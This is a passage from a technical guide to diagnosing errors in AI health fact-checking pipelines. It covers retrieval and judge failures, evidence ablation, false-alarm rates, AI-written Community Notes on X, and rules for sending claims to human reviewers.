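| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The judge misreads the evidence, or the reference label is wrong |
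| Right | Right | Right | No visible fault, though the judge may be answering from memory |

Deka and Singh ran this comparison on the 1,752 test claims in their merged benchmark, using language models, including Qwen3.6-27B, that gave only a label. The models' average macro-F1 was 0.331 from the claim alone, 0.343 with retrieved PubMed abstracts and 0.648 with the reference evidence. The models could use good evidence, but the search rarely supplied it.

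The gap between 0.343 and 0.648 probably overstates how much error the search causes. More than half of the test claims come from PUBHEALTH, whose reference evidence comes from journalists' own articles. These articles may state the verdict outright, which no PubMed abstract would do.

The search put the paper that a claim came from among its first ten results in only 22.4% of cases (recall at ten), but Deka and Singh could calculate this for just 477 claims. By their figures for each source, about 94 of the 107 papers found were for claims from PubMedQA, which are drawn from PubMed abstracts. For the other sources, the search found about 13 of 372 papers. It found none of the 90 papers behind the SciFact claims, yet the retrieved abstracts raised the models' F1 on those claims from 0.291 to 0.486. Either other papers served nearly as well, or the two datasets number their papers differently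 and the matching failed.

A related test replaces one stage's output with the correct output and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), correct notes on each document improved every measure of citation quality, while correct labels for the type of conflict improved only how well the answer handled the conflict. Neither replacement changed average decision accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points, but the models were already 93% to 98% accurate, so they had little room to improve.

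### Utility recovery

Labels alone hide smaller effects, because evidence can make a judge less sure of the right answer without changing its verdict. Deka and Singh therefore measure how much of the benefit of the reference evidence the retrieved evidence provides. They use the probability that a model gives to the correct label in each of the three conditions:

utility recovery = (probability with retrieved evidence − probability from claim alone) / (probability with reference evidence − probability from claim alone)

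Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 from the claim alone, 0.9 with the reference evidence and 0.3 with the retrieved evidence. The reference evidence raises the probability by 0.5 and the retrieved evidence lowers it by 0.1, so the utility recovery is −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2. A score of 1 would mean the retrieved evidence helped as much as the reference evidence, and a negative score means it made the correct label less probable than it was with the claim alone.

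The overall score is the average over all claims for which the reference evidence helps, which was about two-thirds of the cases in this test. Each claim's score is limited to between −1 and 1. Without that limit, a claim on which the reference evidence added only 0.01 and the retrieved evidence took away 0.3 would score −30 and swamp the rest. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

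Three small medical classifiers, BioBERT, BioLinkBERT and PubMedBERT, had average scores between −0.11 and −0.20. Retrieved abstracts corrected a wrong verdict in 14% to 16% of cases and spoiled a right one in about 28%. The effect depended heavily on the source of the claims:

| Source | Test claims | Utility recovery, classifiers | Language models' F1, claim alone → retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
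| PubMedQA | 105 | 0.68 | 0.118 → 0.502 |
| SciFact | 90 | 0.44 | 0.291 → 0.486 |
| HealthVer | 510 | −0.03 | 0.453 → 0.408 |
| HealthFC | 73 | −0.22 | 0.335 → 0.471 |
| PUBHEALTH | 974 | −0.38 | 0.257 → 0.224 |

PubMed is a poor place to check many PUBHEALTH claims, such as one blaming a "Deep State" plot for a train crash involving members of Congress. The overall gain for language models, from 0.331 to 0.343, therefore combines large improvements on small sources with a loss on the largest one.

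Developers should calculate utility recovery for their own judge, because the same HealthFC abstracts harmed the classifiers and helped the language models. Deka and Singh simulated a system that searched PubMed only for sources with a positive score, which raised the language models' F1 to 0.381. But the simulation took its scores from the same claims it was tested on, and it excluded the abstracts that had helped the language models on HealthFC.

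### Verdicts that changed after the judge

Many checkers run validation rules, small programs that inspect the judge's reply and can replace its verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, from November 2026, recorded the verdict before and after these rules ran. The checker used the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 on 293 claims, which were not chosen for being about health. Of these, 193 came from FEVER and its successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 came from AVeriTeC. In the first test, the checker searched collections that held only evidence annotators had selected, so almost any search would find it.

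The checker abstained on 34 claims that it should have marked as supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the packet contained all the reference evidence. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33, and validation rules changed its verdict to "not enough evidence" on the other 18.

One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The packet contained a sentence saying that the holiday honours them. The judge reasoned that the claim was refuted but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then changed the verdict to an abstention because no passage backed "supported". A measure of retrieval would count this claim as a success, but a measure of accuracy would count it as a failure without showing which stage caused it.

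The most harmful rule dealt with reported speech. When a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checked whether the evidence established who had said what and when. The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. It treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as reported speech because "states" can be a verb. A health checker with such a rule would have the same problem with claims about what an agency "announced".

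Removing all the rules would have corrected the verdict on only ten of the 18 claims, the ones where the judge's own verdict was right. It would also have undone five corrections that the rules made on other claims, so the checker would have had 220 correct verdicts instead of 215. A better repair for the Labor Day error is to take the verdict from the judge's assessment of each passage, which would have given the right answer in all five cases of this kind.

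It is partly a matter of opinion whether the judge's own 15 abstentions were errors. For example, it did not conclude that a science fiction film isn't a horror film. On four claims, the story came from a satirical or fabricated news site, according to the text the judge was given, but it still did not label the event false. The annotators accepted these inferences. Claude sorted the abstentions into types like these and no person checked the results, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

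Other judges had similar problems. Ten models with 9 to 122 billion parameters read identical packets, and each wrongly abstained on 17 to 82 of 215 claims. The 9-billion-parameter model abstained least. However, nobody checked whether these packets contained all the evidence. Across the ten models, an earlier set of rules removed 57 correct verdicts and produced 22 new ones.

### The same claims with a full collection

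The second test replaced the small collections with all of Wikipedia and, for AVeriTeC, with about 73,000 archived web documents. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. For claims with reference evidence and a wrong verdict, the table shows the first stage at which the evidence was missing.

| First gap | Small collections | Full collections |
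|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but not in the search results | 0 | 28 |
| In the results, but not in the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| In the packet, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The main problem moved from the judge to the collection and the search, so a diagnosis made on a small, clean collection may not apply to the web. The last row is less certain for the full AVeriTeC collections, because the count there shows only that some passage from each cited page reached the judge, not necessarily the right one.

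On the Wikipedia claims, by contrast, almost all the lost accuracy came from claims labelled "not enough evidence", where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14 out of 65. Errors on claims with reference evidence stayed at 27. In the small collections, most of the "not enough evidence" claims had no text on their subject, and the judge abstained. When it was given pages on the subject, it usually chose "supported" or "refuted". Nobody checked those verdicts, so some may have been justified.

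Extra searching did not recover the loss. In the most elaborate version, the model chose its own searches and used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. It scored four points higher on FEVER, five lower on FEVER 2.0 and six higher on AVeriTeC, all differences small enough to be due to chance. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for a single search. A simpler version, which checked whether the packet was sufficient before searching again, gained one to four points in one of two runs.

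These results come from one small model's searches, and a stronger model might plan its searches better. The developers also used all 293 claims while building the system, which could have raised or lowered any of the scores. The 714 further claims were new, but they cover only Wikipedia.

### Identical requests with different verdicts

Before attributing an error to a stage, a developer should check that the error happens again. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* set its model to give the most likely output every time, which should make the replies repeatable. Still, when the small-collection test was run twice, 293 requests to the judge were identical in both runs, and the verdict changed on 20 of them. With the full collections, the verdict changed on 32 of 292 identical requests.

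This was barely visible in the overall scores of the small-collection test. Eleven verdicts switched between right and wrong, but the switches nearly cancelled out, so accuracy changed by only one claim in each dataset. The cause is unclear. The team suspected the way the server reused stored calculations, and some later runs matched exactly, including two on all 714 further claims.

Comparing two packets is unreliable if the judge's verdict varies across repeated runs on the same packet. For a single puzzling claim, repeating each condition a few times takes little compute. For a whole test, running the unchanged pipeline twice shows how large a difference must be to be worth explaining. In this study, the team did not treat differences of up to four points as evidence that one method was better.

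### Removing the evidence the judge cited

A correct verdict with a good citation can still come from model memory. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for this by removing the cited evidence. The judge gave a verdict and listed the sentences it relied on. The program deleted those sentences and asked again, up to four times. All the claims were labeled "supported" or "refuted" in the reference data, and a judge that relied on its evidence should have switched to "not enough evidence" once those sentences were gone.

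The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept after the first and fourth deletions. Check-COVID is a set of claims about COVID-19.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45%, then 22% | 37%, then 1% | 34%, then 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25%, then 2% | 24%, then 2% | 29%, then 4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33%, then 5% | 26%, then 0% | 31%, then 0% |
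| Llama 3.1 8B | 56%, then 32% | 52%, then 7% | 55%, then 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained to abstain | 1%, then 0% | 8%, then 0% | 7%, then 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that ordinary models rely more on memory than on the evidence. That fits the results for GPT-4o mini and Llama on FEVER, where both kept a good part of their accuracy after four deletions. It fits the two scientific sets less well, because accuracy there fell almost to zero, and a model answering from memory could keep doing so however much text was missing. A simpler explanation for much of the first-round result is that the documents contained other useful sentences. Deng and colleagues note that annotators often mark enough evidence to settle a claim without marking all of it.

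The retrained model learned from pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without, and the right answer to the one without was to abstain. Its accuracy with full evidence also rose, from 82.7% to 89.4% on SciFact. Ordinary training, which used only complete examples, made the model rely less on the evidence, and it kept about 85% of its SciFact accuracy after four deletions. Developers who train their own judge should include claims with the evidence removed in the training data. The test left out claims that had lacked evidence from the start, so it doesn't show how well the retrained model handles related but inconclusive studies.

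### How errors build up across stages

Several fairly good stages can make a poor pipeline. As an illustration, suppose extraction succeeds on 90% of claims, the search on 70%, article selection on 90% and the judge on 85%. If the stages fail independently and every stage has to succeed, the pipeline succeeds on

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.48, or 48% of claims.

A perfect judge would raise this only to 57%, while a perfect search would raise it to 69%. Improving the weakest stage brings the largest gain, so it makes sense to measure each stage before paying for a better model.

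Real pipelines don't follow this formula closely. An obscure claim is hard for every stage, so the stages tend to fail on the same claims, which leaves more claims with no failure. Later stages can also make up for earlier failures. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,500 runs of five question-answering pipelines that were not built for health claims. At least one stage was faulty in 37% of the runs, and more than a third of those runs still ended with a correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot correctly explained what GDPR stands for although the search had missed the definition, because the model had learned it in training. The same search fault would matter for a question about a company's own rules.

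Of the 357 runs with a wrong answer, 71% had a fault before the final stage. The earlier fault may not have caused every one of those errors, since the last stage may have failed too.

Naveed and colleagues also built RAGLog, a program that looks for faulty stages without reference answers, which a live health checker seldom has. It reads the record of each call to a model or database and combines fixed rules, text similarity and checks by a small language model. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it reached an F1 of 0.73 on faults that occurred naturally, compared with 0.58 for the coding agent Claude Code and 0.52 for Codex. Analysing each run took about five seconds and cost half a cent. RAGLog could help pick runs for a person to inspect, but it makes too many mistakes to identify the cause of an error on its own.

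### False alarms when false claims are rare

A checker can look accurate in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and the checker flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It then flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so about 70% of its flags are false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
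| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, a precision of 30%. On a test set with 500 false claims and 500 true ones, the same checker would raise 400 correct flags and 50 incorrect ones, a precision of 89%. Precision is higher on this set because a larger share of the claims are false, not because the checker is better.

For half its flags on the first set to be correct, the checker would have to cut its false alarms from 95 to 40, or about 4% of the true claims. Lowering false alarms would help its users more than raising recall, since even catching all 50 false claims would raise precision only to 34%. A test should contain about the same share of false claims as the posts or answers the checker will handle. Where that isn't possible, developers can recalculate the precision for the expected share, as above.

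### When the reference label is wrong

All these methods depend on reference labels, and people who write medical labels often disagree. In the chatbot answers that Cecil and Freedman studied, the first annotators found only 21% of the factual errors in the final reference labels. Those final labels included medical experts' rulings on disputed sections. The first annotators were medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers, and all three groups had low recall.

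The experts did not agree reliably either. Pairs of them reviewed 114 sections and gave the same answer on 92 (81%). But they saw errors in about 89% of the sections, and two people marking errors at random at that rate would agree about 80% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.05. Most of the sections were already in dispute, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. In 12% of their judgments, the experts said they needed to do more research.

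People can disagree about whether a verdict is correct even when they see the reference evidence. Deka and Singh gave two biotechnology students 100 model outputs with the trusted evidence beside them, and the students agreed on whether the verdict was correct in 69 cases. Their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.265, on a sample chosen to include many difficult outputs. Ratings from language models didn't resolve the disagreement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same outputs, and one matched the students' agreed judgments fairly well while the other hardly matched them at all.

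False claims that annotators missed can change the result of the last calculation. Suppose 30 of the 950 claims labeled "true" are really false. If the checker flags 80% of these, 24 of its 95 apparent false alarms are correct, and its precision is 47% instead of 30%. A developer who didn't know this might spend weeks making the judge more lenient.

A second person should review a sample of the apparent errors before anyone changes the pipeline, ideally without seeing the checker's verdict. The sample should include some claims on which the checker and the label agree, because both can be wrong. If two qualified reviewers still disagree about a claim, the developer should mark its label as doubtful and leave the claim out of each stage's error count.

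## Whole checkers compared with people, and when to hand a claim to a person

A checker's search and judge can each pass separate tests while the checker still reaches verdicts that an expert would reject, so researchers also compare its final verdicts with those of people. The published comparisons are small, and in them models mostly match experts on well-established facts, but they can be too lenient towards false claims and miss dangerous advice.

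### Three tests of final verdicts

*Development and validation of a multi-agent AI pipeline for automated credibility assessment* (Elmitwalli, Mehegan and colleagues, 2025) tested claims about tobacco. *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested claims about the pandemic. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) tested claims about medicines.

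| Subject | Task | Claims | Models | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Score credibility from 0 to 100 | 20 | GPT-4.1 with web search | Two experts, plus a third for disputes | Same level on a five-level scale for 70% of claims |
| COVID-19 | Label true or false | 500 from news and social media | GPT-4 with and without research abstracts | The dataset's own labels | 97.3% correct with retrieval, 85.6% without |
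| Medicines | Label true or false | 20 | GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM 70B, with no retrieval step | Three pharmacists | 100% and 95% agreement |

The tobacco pipeline splits the work among three agents, which are separate calls to the same model with different instructions. One extracts and classifies the claim. Another searches a whitelist of health authorities and research databases. The last scores the claim, giving 40% of the weight to the quality of the evidence and 25% to scientific consensus. The scores differed from the experts' by 6.25 points on average. The pipeline agreed with the experts' final ratings (kappa 0.68) nearly as well as the two experts agreed with each other (0.74). It took under seven seconds per claim, while the experts took two to four hours.

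The average does not show that the pipeline overrated false claims. The experts rated six of the 20 claims as unlikely or highly unlikely to be credible, and the pipeline scored all six 10 to 20 points higher than the experts did. For example, the pipeline gave "E-cigarettes are completely safe for long-term use" 25 points, while the experts gave it 10. Elmitwalli and colleagues call this bias conservative because it may protect legitimate information from being wrongly flagged, but it is the wrong bias for a program meant to catch misinformation.

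The COVID-19 study had no human comparison group, so it shows only how much retrieval helped. The best version searched about 127,000 abstracts, graded the results for relevance and rewrote the query if they were off topic. The team also tested 500 claims that GPT-4 had written from the same abstracts. GPT-4 got 96.0% of these right without retrieval, so retrieval could improve accuracy only slightly.

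A high score for labels is weak evidence that the explanations are good. In one example from the paper, the checker labelled as true the false claim that scientists had confirmed direct transmission of COVID-19 from pangolins to humans, and it cited papers about future waves of infection. The checker was assessing a different claim, unless someone copied the wrong answer into the paper's table.

The medicines study did not test a full pipeline. Ryan and colleagues gave the models no documents. They ran GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website in September 2024 and did not report whether it searched the web. Most of the claims concerned the uses and side effects of drugs, which reference books cover well. OpenBioLLM's only wrong answer was that chlorphenamine, an antihistamine, cannot relieve allergy symptoms in babies as young as one month. With only 20 claims, GPT-4o's perfect result is compatible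 with a true error rate of about 15%.

In a more worrying case from the same study, a hypothetical 23-year-old who may be pregnant is taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. GPT-4o's answer told her in one place to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test and in another to stop immediately. The pharmacists wanted her to stop immediately. When the researchers asked both models to fact-check the answer, each extracted 13 claims and labeled them all true. A separate check for contradictions also missed the problem. Checking claims one by one can therefore approve advice that would lead a patient to wait too long.

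### Health notes on X

Community Notes lets users of X write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X displays a note only if enough raters with different views find it helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 30,791 health notes written up to August 2025. The median time was 10.4 hours from a post to its first note, and another 7.2 hours from that note to its first verdict. The paper adds these figures to get a median delay of 17.6 hours, although the sum of two medians only approximates the median total. More seriously, 87.9% of the notes never received enough ratings for a verdict, so X never displayed them.

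The team built CrowdNotes+, a program that writes notes with a language model. The model either uses the sources a human contributor cited or searches for its own. In searches, the researchers limited it to the same number of sources and to pages available when the human wrote the note. They tested 15 models on 1,268 posts. The crowd had rated the human note helpful for half of these posts and rejected it for the other half. The table shows the percentage of notes that passed automated checks for relevant sources, faithful use of those sources and helpfulness.

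| Writer | Human note rated helpful | Human note rejected | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 73.2% | 5.5% | 39.4% |
| o3, using the human's sources | 86.9% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| o3, using its own search | 92.1% | 70.2% | 81.2% |
| MedGemma 27B, using its own search | 79.8% | 58.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, using its own search | 49.1% | 36.3% | 42.7% |

The last column exaggerates the models' advantage, because other users had already rejected half of the human notes. Against the notes that X displayed, o3 led by 19 points and the small Llama model did much worse than people.

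### Can models score their own kind of work?

An obvious objection is that models did most of the scoring. GPT-4.1, which was also one of the 15 writers, judged whether the sources were relevant and whether the note represented them faithfully. A smaller model, HealthJudge, then rated helpfulness. It was trained on the crowd's ratings, which, according to the paper, reward fluent writing over accuracy. None of the checks directly tested whether the note was medically true.

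To test the judges, Wu and colleagues had three graduate students review 100 of GPT-4.1's decisions on relevance and 100 on faithfulness. The majority accepted all but one, but the students saw each decision and its reasoning before they responded, which makes agreement more likely. HealthJudge matched the crowd's ratings about 81% of the time on 1,000 held-out notes.

The third test is the most convincing. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of notes without knowing who had written them, and preferred o3's note to the human one in 87 cases. The crowd had also rejected half of the human notes in this test. Even if o3 beat all 50 rejected notes, it must have beaten at least 37 of the other 50. MedGemma won 62 of its 100 comparisons, so its result could come largely from beating rejected notes.

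The team's 2026 successor, EvoNote, learns from its past notes. As *Better with Experience* describes, a judge reviews each finished note and the steps that led to it, and another program turns the review into short lessons. One lesson might be to look up the original source and the denominator when a post quotes a statistic. The model retrieves lessons that fit each new post, without retraining. It can also abstain if the evidence is too weak.

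EvoNote used MedGemma 27B and took just under two minutes per note. A GPT-4.1 judge preferred its notes to human ones in 89.6% of 1,200 cases, compared with 84.3% for a version without the memory. The memory made no difference on the 38 posts that had no similar earlier post. On 300 newer posts whose human notes had no verdict yet, the judge rated 82.0% of EvoNote's notes and 45.3% of the human notes helpful.

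The validation was better this time. People who had not seen the judge's choices agreed with them in 91% of cases. In a separate check that included the judge's reasons, people accepted 98% of its choices. The two tests asked slightly different questions, but the gap fits the concern that people are more likely to accept a machine's choice when they see its reasoning.

### What X runs now

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI programs that propose Community Notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the first seven months and all subjects, not just health. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes succeeded. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need a note.

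AI notes were written faster than human ones but took about as long to reach a verdict. The median was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Most notes of both kinds stayed unresolved. If voting on health notes still takes about seven hours, a program that writes a note in two minutes can remove only part of the delay. In July 2026, X's owner said the company would message users about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). That could help people who saw a post before its correction appeared.

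AI programs wrote 7.4% of notes in R Street's data, but their share has since grown quickly. X's team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) that one program, the Community Writer, now produces 52% of the notes X displays. Users still decide which notes appear, but DiResta points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. X therefore supplies many of the notes and also sets the rules for displaying them. Meta has a Community Notes system too, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to reporting that questions Meta's claim that the system is bigger than fact-checking.

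On X, human raters review every note before it appears. A health checker that handles thousands of claims can't ask a crowd about each one, so it needs a way to pick out the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

### Disagreement between judges

One promising signal is disagreement between two judges. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 heart disease questions from memory. GPT-4.1 mini then checked each claim in the answers against five passages from European guidelines. To find out how many errors it had accepted, the team did the following:

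1. They took 300 claims that GPT-4.1 mini had marked as supported.
2. They gave GPT-5.4 the same claims and passages. It disagreed about 11 claims.
3. A clinician reviewed all 11 disputed claims and 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

The clinician found errors in three of the 11 disputed claims (27.3%) and two of the 89 others (2.2%). Because the clinician reviewed a much larger share of the disputed claims, the overall error rate has to weight the two groups by their size:

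(11/300) × 27.3% + (289/300) × 2.2% = 3.2%

The confidence interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. The 27.3% is even less certain, with an interval of 9.7% to 56.6%, because it is based on three errors and one clinician's judgement. All five errors were small deviations, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

Masimov and colleagues recommend sending disputed claims to a person. If a checker accepted 1,000 claims a day with the same error rates, the second judge would dispute about 37 of them, and a reviewer would find about ten errors there. Reviewing 37 random claims would uncover only about one. Another 22 errors would remain among the 963 claims on which the judges agreed. Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose what to review first, but on these figures it would catch only about a third of the accepted errors. They suggest that a second judge could catch most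 of them, because it objected to three of the five in their sample. But the sample included every disputed claim and less than a third of the rest, so it overrepresents the errors that the second judge catches.

A second judge is cheap; the team paid $6.34 for 906 second opinions, less than a cent each. A model from another company is a better choice, because GPT-5.4 was judging answers it had written and may have repeated its own mistakes.

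Agreement that a claim is false is less reassuring. GPT-4.1 mini rejected claims 606 times, counting repeats, and only 284 of those rejections (47%) caught real errors. When GPT-5.4 also rejected the claim, the share rose to 61%. Some of the other rejected claims followed an older guideline or a different source, but in many cases the judge had misread the passages.

### Letting the checker correct the answer

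False alarms do more damage if the pipeline acts on them. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 rewrote every rejected claim. This removed most of the errors, but the rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 that remained in the final answers, sometimes by changing a claim that had been correct.

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design on 215 questions about cancer and neurology. GPT-4o wrote an answer using medical guidelines and split it into single facts. It then checked each fact against seven newly retrieved passages and rewrote the facts it considered false. Medical experts reviewed the results.

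| Questions | False facts found | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (50, used for development) | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital cancer board (40) | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

The corrections helped more often than they hurt, especially on real cases, where the first answers had the most room for improvement. But outside the development questions, the checker missed about half of the false facts. The 80% hallucination detection rate in the abstract comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the development questions. GPT-4o's rates ranged from 0% to 50%, based on very few cases.

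These results support automatic correction of drafts that a clinician will read anyway. They support publishing corrections without review less strongly, because a patient can't tell which answers the program has made worse. The process also used about ten times as much text as writing the answer alone, which adds cost and delay.

### Which claims to settle automatically

No study has tested a complete set of rules for handing claims to people, but the evidence suggests a reasonable starting point. A pipeline can settle a claim without a person if a mistake would do little harm, two different judges agree, and a trustworthy source directly addresses the same patients, dose and outcome as the claim. "Paracetamol lowers fever" would usually qualify. The table lists suggestions for other claims.

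| Signal | Action | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong verdict could cause serious harm | Always send to a person | Catches dangerous errors that both judges miss | Delays the claims on which speed matters most |
| The judges disagree | Send to a person | Errors were about twelve times as common among disputed claims in the cardiology test | Misses errors that the judges share |
| Good studies still conflict after the pipeline compares their patients, doses and outcomes | Send to a person | Judges often misread this kind of conflict | The reviewer may need hours and still find no clear answer |
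| No article directly addresses the claim | Search again, then answer "not enough evidence" | Avoids guessing from related studies | A specialist might know of evidence that the search missed |

The harm rule should come first, because the isotretinoin answer would have passed every other test. A program can look for warning signs such as pregnancy, young children, unusual doses, or advice to stop a prescribed drug or postpone urgent care. It will sometimes send harmless claims to a reviewer, but the few minutes this takes matter far less than the harm a missed dangerous claim could do.

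The main argument against this rule is the delay it causes. If a post claims that 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe, readers need a warning before a reviewer is free. The pipeline could immediately show the official dosing advice, marked as provisional, and withhold its own verdict. A provisional warning can also be wrong, and frequent withdrawals would damage trust, so the warning should only quote a health authority.

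For conflicting sources, the rule should count only good studies, and a conflict-aware abstention score could help rank the remaining cases.

Even experts could not settle most of the HealthFC questions, so sending every claim without direct evidence to a person would soon fill the queue. A person should review such a claim only if it is dangerous or spreading quickly.

The number of claims a team can review depends on how thorough the reviews are. Ryan and colleagues' pharmacists took an average of 18 minutes to check the 16 claims in the acne answer, or about a minute per claim. At that rate, the 37 disputed claims in the earlier example would take about 40 minutes. At the tobacco experts' rate of two to four hours per claim, the same 37 claims would take at least 74 hours. A quick check is enough for a claim about a drug's standard dose, but a claim about a disputed treatment needs a longer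 review.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the claims that the pipeline settled on its own, so that the team can estimate how many errors the signals miss. If 2% of settled claims are wrong, 100 reviews will find only about two errors, so the sample has to be fairly large. The team should repeat the check regularly, because the share of wrong verdicts will change as the base rate of false claims changes.

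### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer needs enough material to reach an independent verdict:

- the original post and the extracted claim, with a note if the pipeline inferred it
- the passages on each side, with links, dates, study types and patient groups
- anything missing, such as a dose or a study of the right patients
- the reason for the referral, such as possible harm or conflicting trials

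The reviewer should see several passages for each point. When Vladika, Domres and colleagues had GPT-4o trace facts back to their sources, its first choice was correct in 75% of cases, but its top three included the right passage in 92%.

Deciding whether to show reviewers the judges' verdicts is harder. People may accept a confident explanation without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. Wu and colleagues warn about this and suggest that the software require reviewers to inspect specific passages before approving a note. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations more when the recommendations were presented as separate claims with links to guidelines. More trust is useful if the recommendations are right, but it could also make reviewers less likely to notice a mistake.

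Hiding the verdicts entirely also has a drawback, because Cecil and Freedman found that a model can catch errors that people miss. A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to record a verdict first, then see the judges' verdicts and reasons and revise if needed. This takes longer, so a busy team might reserve it for harmful or disputed claims.

None of these studies measured how often reviewers approve a wrong machine verdict. A team can measure this by adding claims with deliberately wrong verdicts to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The team would need to remove those claims before publishing results.

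One reviewer may not be enough for the hardest claims. The two tobacco experts differed by more than 15 points on six of 20 claims and needed a third expert to settle them. A second reviewer makes sense where a mistake could seriously hurt someone, though it adds to the delay.

The vitamin D post would go to a reviewer under these rules because the pipeline inferred its claim, the dose is unknown, and the trials disagree about some outcomes. Until the reviewer decides, the checker could show the 2024 review's finding that the effect on deaths is unclear. The pipeline can then reuse the reviewer's verdict for other posts that make the same claim, which saves time because health rumours often return. It should send the claim back to a reviewer if a new post gives a different dose or patient group, or if a major new trial appears.
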